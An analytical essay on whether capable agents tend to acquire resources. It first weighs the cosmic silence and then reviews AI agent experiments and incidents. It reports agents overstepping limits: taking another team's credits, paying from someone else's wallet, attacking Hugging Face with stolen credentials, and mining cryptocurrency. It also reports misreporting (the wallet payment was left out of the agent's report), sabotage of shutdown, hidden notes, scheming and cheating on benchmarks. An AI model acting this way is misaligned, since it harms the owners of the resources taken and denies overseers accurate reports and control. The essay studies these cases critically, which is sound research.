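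Advanced agents might turn inward instead of expanding into space. John Smart suggested in 2012 that sufficiently advanced civilisations always leave the visible universe. Armstrong and Sandberg reply that this tendency would have to hold in every civilisation and every group within it, whatever their values. Agents living in simulated worlds would also need energy to run them, so they would still have a reason to gather resources from the outside world even if they lost interest in it.

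Expansion could also be real but hard to see. *Autonomous AI-Cosmoindustry and the Quiet Expansion Filter* (2026) argues that the searches are evidence against civilisations that use the energy of whole galaxies, but don't rule out machines that spread quietly. Such machines could pursue some resources, but they would leave nearly all starlight unused, which is not what we would expect if the extreme pursuit claim were true.

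### Waiting for a colder universe

Sandberg, Armstrong and Ćirković (2017), in *That is not dead which can eternal lie*, proposed that civilisations have already expanded and are now dormant. They called this the aestivation hypothesis, after the summer dormancy of some animals. The civilisations would be waiting for the universe to cool, because the minimum energy needed to erase a bit, known as Landauer's limit, is proportional to temperature. The background radiation in space is now at about 3 K. In about 1.4 trillion years, the temperature of empty space will level off near 3 × 10⁻³⁰ K, so a joule saved until then could erase about 10³⁰ times as many bits as it could now.

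The hypothesis doesn't challenge the usefulness claim, because Sandberg and colleagues assume that nearly all goals benefit from more resources. In their scenario, civilisations take control of a large region and then stop using it. Sandberg and colleagues predict that such civilisations would suppress processes that waste resources needed later, but stars still radiate their energy into space.

In *Comment on 'The aestivation hypothesis for resolving Fermi's paradox'* (2019), Bennett, Hanson and Riedel rejected the physical argument for waiting. Sandberg and colleagues had assumed that the disorder from erased bits must go into the background radiation. A civilisation could instead put it into ordinary matter that isn't yet as disordered as it could be.

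An engine running between two equal blocks, one at 400 K and the other at 100 K, can power a machine that erases bits and puts the resulting entropy into the colder block. If each block needs one joule to warm by one degree, their total entropy has risen by ln(250²/(400 × 100)) ≈ 0.45 joules per kelvin when both reach 250 K, enough to erase about 4.7 × 10²² bits. The temperature of space doesn't appear in the calculation, so waiting for space to cool wouldn't allow the machine to erase more bits.

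A civilisation would gain by waiting only once it had taken all the matter it could reach and used up every such difference. Until then, the cooling of the universe gives it another reason to expand. It can trap some of today's background radiation in an insulated box and later run an engine between the box and the colder radiation outside, so even inert matter is useful for building the walls. If Bennett and colleagues are right, aestivation no longer explains the silence, and the physics favours acquiring resources early.

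### How much the silence counts

Suppose that we expect λ civilisations to have arisen where we could by now have seen them expand, and that each expands visibly with probability *q*. If they arise independently, the probability of seeing nothing is:

P(silence) = e^(−λ*q*)

The table compares a strong tendency to expand (*q* = 0.9) with a weak one (*q* = 0.1). The last column shows how many times more likely silence is if the tendency is weak than if it is strong.

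| Expected civilisations, λ | Silence if the tendency is strong | Silence if it is weak | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 99.1% | 99.9% | 1.01 |
| 1 | 41% | 90% | 2.2 |
| 10 | 0.012% | 37% | 3,000 |

If civilisations are rare, the silence is almost no evidence about whether agents tend to acquire resources, because we would expect it either way. But it is overwhelming evidence that the tendency is weak if there should have been ten civilisations.

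We don't know which row describes our universe. Suppose we give even odds to λ = 0.01 and λ = 10, and separately to a strong and a weak tendency. Silence is then 1.4 times as likely under a weak tendency as under a strong one, which raises the probability of a weak tendency from 50% to 58%. The probability that civilisations are rare rises much further, from 50% to 84%. Raising the higher value of λ wouldn't make much difference, because the ratio of 1.4 can't rise much above 2 as long as we give even odds to a nearly empty universe.

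Even if agents have a motive to expand, *q* could also be low because civilisations might destroy themselves first, or because interstellar travel might be harder than Armstrong and Sandberg think. And if expanding civilisations prevent others from arising in the space they occupy, as in the grabby model, observers like us will always find their own neighbourhood unoccupied, however strong the tendency to expand is. Only civilisations close enough to see but too far to have reached us should count towards λ, and the faster civilisations expand, the fewer of these there are.

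## What AI agents have done when resources were within reach

AI agents are easier to study than distant civilisations because researchers can give them a goal, leave money or computing capacity within reach and record what they do. Researchers have run many such tests since 2025, and companies have reported cases in which agents took things nobody had offered them.

### What would count as evidence

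An agent that rents a server because its owner asked for one is only following an instruction. Cases are good evidence for the pursuit claim, that most capable agents would try to acquire more resources, if they meet these conditions:

- Nobody asked the agent to acquire the resource.
- The agent acquires it because it helps with some further goal.
- Agents with very different goals do the same.
- Neither the wording of the prompt nor the imitation of human text explains the behaviour better.

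An experiment can give an agent its goal in the prompt and still test the argument, which is about what else the agent will do to reach that goal. Omohundro's chess robot also got its goal from its designers. *SchemeArena* (2026) tested whether agents scheme, which roughly means covertly pursuing a goal against their overseers' wishes. When the prompt included an explicit long-term goal, four models schemed in 74% to 81% of cases, and adding pressure had little further effect. This fits the view that having a goal leads to instrumental behaviour, though a prompt that stresses a goal may also lead a model to treat rule-breaking as permitted.

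According to *Instrumental Choices* (Wiedermann-Möller, Dung and Andriushchenko, 2026), some studies found that models often sabotaged attempts to shut them down, but later analysis traced much of this behavior to ambiguous prompts.

Imitation is harder to rule out, because a language model that grabs food in a story about starvation may just be continuing the story as a human writer might. Imitated resource-seeking could do as much harm as any other kind, but it wouldn't support the argument that agents tend to acquire resources whatever their goals, because it would depend on the model's training data.

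### Office tasks with a forbidden shortcut

In *Evaluating the Paperclip Maximizer* (2025), Yufei He and colleagues tested language models directly for instrumental goals and asked whether training with rewards makes such goals more likely. Wiedermann-Möller and colleagues consider many tests of this kind too narrow or too reliant on special pressure. They also point out that an action's usefulness for a model's goal doesn't show that the model took it for that reason.

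They designed their own test to separate these possibilities. Ten models worked through seven office tasks on a simulated computer, each with an official procedure and a shortcut. In one task, the agent had to keep a cloud service running despite a budget shortfall. It could scale the service down and request more money, or take credits from another team without the finance department's approval. In another, it had to submit a computing job before a deadline and could use a more privileged account that wasn't its own. Other shortcuts involved disabling shutdown controls or hiding notes for future sessions.

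The researchers ran each task in eight versions, three times per model, for a total of 1,680 runs. They counted shortcuts mainly by checking the state of the computer afterwards rather than relying on the models' descriptions of what they had done. Agents took the shortcut in 86 runs, or 5.1%. Gemini 3 Flash and Gemini 3.1 Pro did so about 17% of the time, and the other eight models did so 2.2% of the time. Two of those eight, Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.5, never did. When the official procedure was open, agents completed nearly 99% of the tasks and used that procedure to complete about 96%.

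The differences between versions show more about why agents took the shortcut. Each row covers 210 runs.

| Version of the task | Runs with the shortcut | Rate |
|---|---|---|
| Shortcut forbidden, official procedure open | 4 | 1.9% |
| The same, but success is critical | 4 | 1.9% |
| Policy on the shortcut is vague | 14 | 6.7% |
| Shortcut permitted and useful | 17 | 8.1% |
| Shortcut permitted but useless | 1 | 0.5% |
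| Shortcut forbidden, official procedure blocked | 37 | 17.6% |

When the shortcut was permitted but useless, agents almost never took it. This is the best evidence in the study that agents took shortcuts because they helped with the task, since a model with a general tendency to move credits would have moved them whether or not it helped. Telling agents that success was critical did not change how often they took the shortcut, but blocking the official procedure increased the rate about ninefold.

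In 74 of the 83 cases where the shortcut clearly served the task, the agent had tried the official procedure first. In one blocked budget task, GLM-5.1 was 500 credits short, so it took 500 credits from another team and said the finance department would sort it out later. In the same situation, GPT-5.5 reported the shortfall and left the task unfinished.

Each model faced the blocked version only 21 times, so a clean record doesn't prove that a model is safe. Even if the runs were independent, a model that took the shortcut 13% of the time would have a 5% chance of never doing so in 21 runs. Models may also behave better when they suspect a test, though the researchers found clear signs of such suspicion in only 11 of the 1,680 runs.

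Mia Hopman and colleagues (2026) also found low rates when they tested for resource acquisition, self-preservation and goal protection in realistic settings. Their results changed a lot when they added prompt lines encouraging agents to act independently. Wiedermann-Möller and colleagues warn against comparing the two studies' rates, because Hopman and colleagues counted only covert pursuit of goals that the prompt hadn't supplied.

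### Simulated worlds with scarce energy

In *Do Large Language Model Agents Exhibit a Survival Instinct?*, Masumori and Ikegami (2025) placed language model agents on a simulated grid with patches of energy. An agent used 2 units of energy to move and 1 to stay still, and died when it ran out. It could share energy, use 150 units to reproduce, or kill a neighbour and take its energy. The researchers explained these rules in the prompt but gave the agents no goal.

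In the harshest test, two agents started next to each other with 20 units of energy each and no other energy available. An agent that stayed still would last about 20 steps, or about 40 if it killed the other. GPT-4o attacked in 83% of trials and two Gemini models attacked in 50%, while the other five models never attacked. Claude 3.5 Haiku shared energy in 83% of trials. These percentages are all multiples of one-sixth, which suggests each model had only six trials, so 50% probably means attacks in three trials.

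Adding the sentence "You are a player in a simulation game" reduced GPT-4o's attack rate from 83% to 17%. Masumori and Ikegami suggest that the attacks without it may therefore have reflected a genuine survival instinct. I think imitation is a better explanation, because the added sentence changed what kind of story the model was continuing but not how much energy the agent gained from an attack.

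In another test, Masumori and Ikegami told agents to fetch treasure, sometimes from beyond a lethal patch of poison. When the poison was in the way, four of the eight models complied in only a third of the trials, although three of those four had always complied when the path was safe. Instrumental convergence wouldn't predict this either, because an agent that wants to survive only so that it can fetch the treasure has no reason to give up the treasure to survive. Masumori and Ikegami attribute the survival behaviour to patterns in human writing.

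When energy was plentiful, the models differed in how much they sought. GPT-4.1-mini agents stayed in rich areas once they had plenty and could no longer reproduce, while GPT-4o agents kept exploring. In a separate experiment with GPT-4o-mini, most agents reproduced soon after reaching the 150 units of energy they needed, but a substantial minority first built up much larger reserves, which is among the few signs in these experiments of agents gathering more than they immediately needed.

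*Survival Games* (2025) describes a harsher design, in which language models play two humans and a robot who each start with a fixed supply of food. They can give food away or take it from each other, but no new food appears. This design can test whether an agent will rob others, but it can't easily distinguish hoarding from meeting a need, because the agents will eventually need all the food there is.

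*The Energy Society* (2026) gives each agent a budget of tokens, the small pieces of text that a language model produces. Thinking uses up tokens, and an agent that runs out stops for good. Larger models consistently used more tokens than they gained, even when the researchers stopped charging them extra for their size. An agent that was good at building up resources would presumably have learned to write less. The larger models may have lacked that skill or not aimed to save, but in either case their greater ability didn't make them accumulate more.

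### A wallet, a mining operation and a break-in

Some of the most informative cases weren't designed as tests of resource acquisition. On 26 June 2026, an OpenAI agent was working on a cryptocurrency trading app. According to Tom's Hardware's *Crafty OpenAI agent willingly stole crypto from an account it didn't own*, its assignment included getting the app's contracts to work on Sepolia, a practice version of the Ethereum network. This required a fee in test tokens, which the agent didn't have.

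*A rogue OpenAI agent robbed a crypto wallet to obtain funds* (Grigera Naón, 2026) reports that the agent first tried to get free tokens from services for developers. When that failed, it paid a fee from someone else's wallet. It had considered whether it had permission and decided that the payment was acceptable, partly because the tokens had no cash value. It left the payment out of its final report, and OpenAI discovered the payment only in an audit three months later.

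This is a small-scale version of Omohundro's chess robot robbing a bank. Nobody asked the agent to take the tokens, and they clearly helped it do its task. It tried the permitted method first, as had most of the agents that misbehaved in the office tests. But the tokens it spent paid the task's fees, so the case isn't evidence that it wanted money for anything else.

The break-in at Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models and data, was much larger. In July 2026 OpenAI launched tens of thousands of agents on ExploitGym, a benchmark in which an agent must break into a piece of software through a particular weakness and bring back a piece of data, called a flag, as proof. Some of the tasks were impossible because the weakness didn't allow a break-in. METR, an independent evaluator of AI systems, found in its *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration*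 (2026) that about 1,200 agents communicated on an unauthorised message board and about 700 of them attacked Hugging Face.

The agents had worked out how to produce the flags without breaking into the software, but they believed the scoring program would check how they had got them. They hoped that Hugging Face's private data would include records of other runs that showed how the scoring program worked. In trying to find out, they used other people's login credentials, ran code on Hugging Face's servers, and used a cloud computer that a customer of another company had rented. They also gained administrator access to a software repository inside OpenAI.

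METR concluded that the agents' main motive seemed to be understanding the scorer, more than stealing answers. As far as METR could tell, OpenAI hadn't implemented the check that the agents thought might reject their flags, so the flags they already had would probably have passed. The agents' belief that access would help was enough to motivate them to seek it.

The prompt probably doesn't explain the attack. *The OpenAI models that hacked Hugging Face* notes that ExploitGym's published prompts tightly restrict both the target and the method, although its author had not seen OpenAI's own version. According to *OpenAI offers straight laced postmortem*, OpenAI listed persistence on seemingly impossible tasks among the causes. This resembles the result of the office tests, where blocking the official procedure had the largest effect.

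OpenAI reports that during tests by the UK AI Security Institute, its model GPT-5.6 Sol registered accounts with outside companies and reused an access token that another laboratory's agent had left in public while it was looking for a way to retrieve a flag. The institute said a possible cause was that nobody had told the agents which uses of the internet to avoid.

The case of ROME, a coding agent trained on Alibaba's cloud, is harder to interpret. Its developers confirm in *Let It Flow* (2025) that the agent used their assigned processors to mine cryptocurrency, running calculations that can earn digital coins. After security alerts flagged suspicious traffic, they matched the alerts to episodes in which the agent was using tools and running code. The agent hadn't been prompted to mine, and its tasks didn't require it.

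Mining looks like an attempt to earn money, the most general resource. The developers call it an "instrumental side effect" of training with rewards, but don't identify any goal the coins would have served. The agent might have been trying to get funds, stumbled on mining while trying out actions, or repeated something from the code it had learned from. Agents sometimes take unrequested actions with no obvious use. *The Hugging Face Incident* recalls that Anthropic's Mythos model reached the open internet in a test and then posted details of how it had done so on obscure public websites, apparently to demonstrate its success.

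We can't infer from these cases how often agents behave this way, because investigators and journalists look for striking ones. METR's catalogue *Documented AI Agent Incidents* contains 44 cases in which agents clearly acted against their users' intentions, and 25 of them involved both overreach and deception. METR selected the most interesting cases from its own tests and otherwise relied mainly on what companies chose to publish, so it can't rule out more severe incidents that it never heard about.

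### Taking for a task and building a stock

An agent can take a resource because its current task requires it, or build up a general stock for whatever it may want to do later. Someone who borrows a neighbour's ladder without asking has behaved badly, but their aim is different from that of someone who empties every shed in the street. The worry about resource acquisition is mostly about stockpiling, because a single task may need few resources.

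| Case | What the agents took | What it was for | Task or stock |
|---|---|---|---|
| Office test | Credits from another team | Covering a shortfall | Task |
| Sepolia wallet | Test tokens | Paying a fee | Task |
| Hugging Face | Credentials, access and use of a cloud computer | Learning about the scorer | Task |
| Shared message boards | Space on other people's systems | Storing information and tools for many agents | Partly stock |
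| ROME | Processor time | Unknown | Possibly stock |
| Simulated world | Another agent's energy | Staying alive longer | No task given |

In most of the clear cases, agents took resources to complete a task. The amounts or targets matched what they needed, and they pursued a resource less once it stopped helping. At Hugging Face, the agents' activity dropped sharply on 12 July. METR attributes the drop partly to many runs ending and partly to the lack of anything useful for tricking the scorer.

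The message boards are the main exception. Agents with many different tasks left messages, cheating methods and shared tools there, and newly launched agents picked them up. Some set up devices that would send information about the scorer back to the board after their runs ended. Engadget's *OpenAI responds after report exposed another incident* describes an earlier case in which OpenAI's agents reportedly made more than 15,000 edits to a German-language wiki. OpenAI has acknowledged that its agents used wikis as improvised message boards, according to Calcalist's *OpenAI admits its AI agents used a wiki as a springboard*.

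A message board full of methods is a stock of resources, because it helps agents with tasks that nobody has given them yet. But the uses METR describes were narrow, mainly passing or cheating on one benchmark. Some agents also volunteered for experiments that could ruin their own runs, to gain information for the group. Under Omohundro's argument, we would expect an agent that wants only to complete its own task to protect its prospects instead. Recruiters looked for agents with little budget left, or told agents that their chance of a score was already gone, which made the sacrifice smaller. METR also found that agents were generally inclined to help their peers.

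The clearest example of an agent accumulating more than it needed comes from a much simpler system, which Thorstad describes. Researchers trained an agent to open chests with keys. When they moved it to a place with plenty of keys, it collected keys and ignored the chests. Keys had been useful for so long during training that the agent had come to seek them for their own sake. The extra keys served no further goal, so this isn't instrumental convergence. But it shows another way that training can produce hoarding, and an agent of this kind would not stop when its task was done.

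Thorstad thinks language models are unlikely to make the same mistake, because they can explain why it is a mistake. When asked about the strategy, GPT-4o called it inefficient. None of the recent cases clearly contradicts Thorstad's view, though ROME's mining might if its developers found that the agent valued the coins for their own sake.

### Knowing that something is unacceptable

Thorstad argues more broadly that language models understand which means are unacceptable, so they are less likely to pursue a badly specified goal by any means. To illustrate, Thorstad asked GPT-4o to imagine being a superintelligent computer whose only aim was to cure cancer as quickly as possible, and asked whether it would infect everyone with tumours to speed up its research. The model refused and gave sensible moral reasons.

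The incidents show that an agent can understand a limit and cross it anyway. In 69 of the 83 office cases, the agent had opened the relevant policy, or another document that stated the limit, before taking the shortcut. METR found that agents recognised the attack on Hugging Face as outside their task and unethical. Of the 533 agents that had been on the message board for at least four hours beforehand, more than 90% soon joined in. (One agent that METR describes did call the activity malicious and refused, according to *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior*.)

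Some models also judge their own conduct less well than they judged Thorstad's question. Axios' *AI's alarming new skill* (2026) reports that the UK AI Security Institute found that GPT-5.6 Sol attempted to cheat in 12.6% of runs of its cybersecurity tests and Claude Mythos Preview in 7.8%. Cheating meant taking an out-of-scope or forbidden action to reach the task's goal. When questioned afterwards, models described their cheating as wrong less than half the time.

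Thorstad could reply that none of this comes close to disempowering humanity. The agent that used the wallet considered the likely harm, and it might have refused to spend tokens with real value. Understanding the policy also seems to have some effect. When Wiedermann-Möller and colleagues repeated the blocked version of three tasks with the Gemini models, a reminder of the policy cut shortcuts from 13 in 18 runs to 4. A single-minded maximiser would have ignored the reminder unless it expected a penalty.

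I think this weakens Thorstad's argument but doesn't refute it. Models clearly respond to more than one goal, and some reliably leave a task unfinished when the only way to complete it is forbidden. But Thorstad's example concerned what a model *said* it would do about an enormous and obvious wrong. In the incidents, agents had a task to finish and the wrongs were smaller, so the agents could find excuses. They still attacked a real company for a benchmark score, which suggests that even a small gain can lead an agent to do something it knows is wrong.

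### What this suggests about more capable agents

Most of these agents had little reason to stockpile resources, because they couldn't use them after their runs ended. The office tasks were short and had definite endings, so the lack of hoarding in them is weak evidence about agents that will run for months and keep what they acquire.

Longer tasks also make it harder to distinguish taking resources for a task from building a stock of them. An agent whose task is to make a company as profitable as possible over ten years might need cash reserves, spare computing capacity and good relations with suppliers, none of which it has to assign to a particular use in advance. If such an agent took whatever helped with its task, as the agent with the wallet did, it would accumulate resources in general without needing a new motive.

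More capable agents might take fewer shortcuts or more. They will more often succeed by permitted means, and agents took far fewer shortcuts when those means worked. But they can also find more ways to take things when they get stuck, and people will probably give them harder tasks. GPT-5.5 took no shortcuts in the office tests published in May 2026. By July, its successor GPT-5.6 Sol was among the models OpenAI ran on ExploitGym, although the main model in the Hugging Face attack was a more persistent internal one. The two settings were too different to show that newer models are worse, but good behaviour on short tasks doesn't guarantee good behaviour on long and sometimes impossible ones.

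A better test of accumulation would give agents various long-running goals, some open-ended and some easy to complete, and let them keep what they acquired. Researchers could then vary whether a reserve would be useful later, as Wiedermann-Möller and colleagues varied the usefulness of shortcuts. If agents with many different goals built reserves only when the reserves would help, that would be strong evidence for the pursuit claim. If they built reserves even when these were useless, they would be more like the agent that collected keys.
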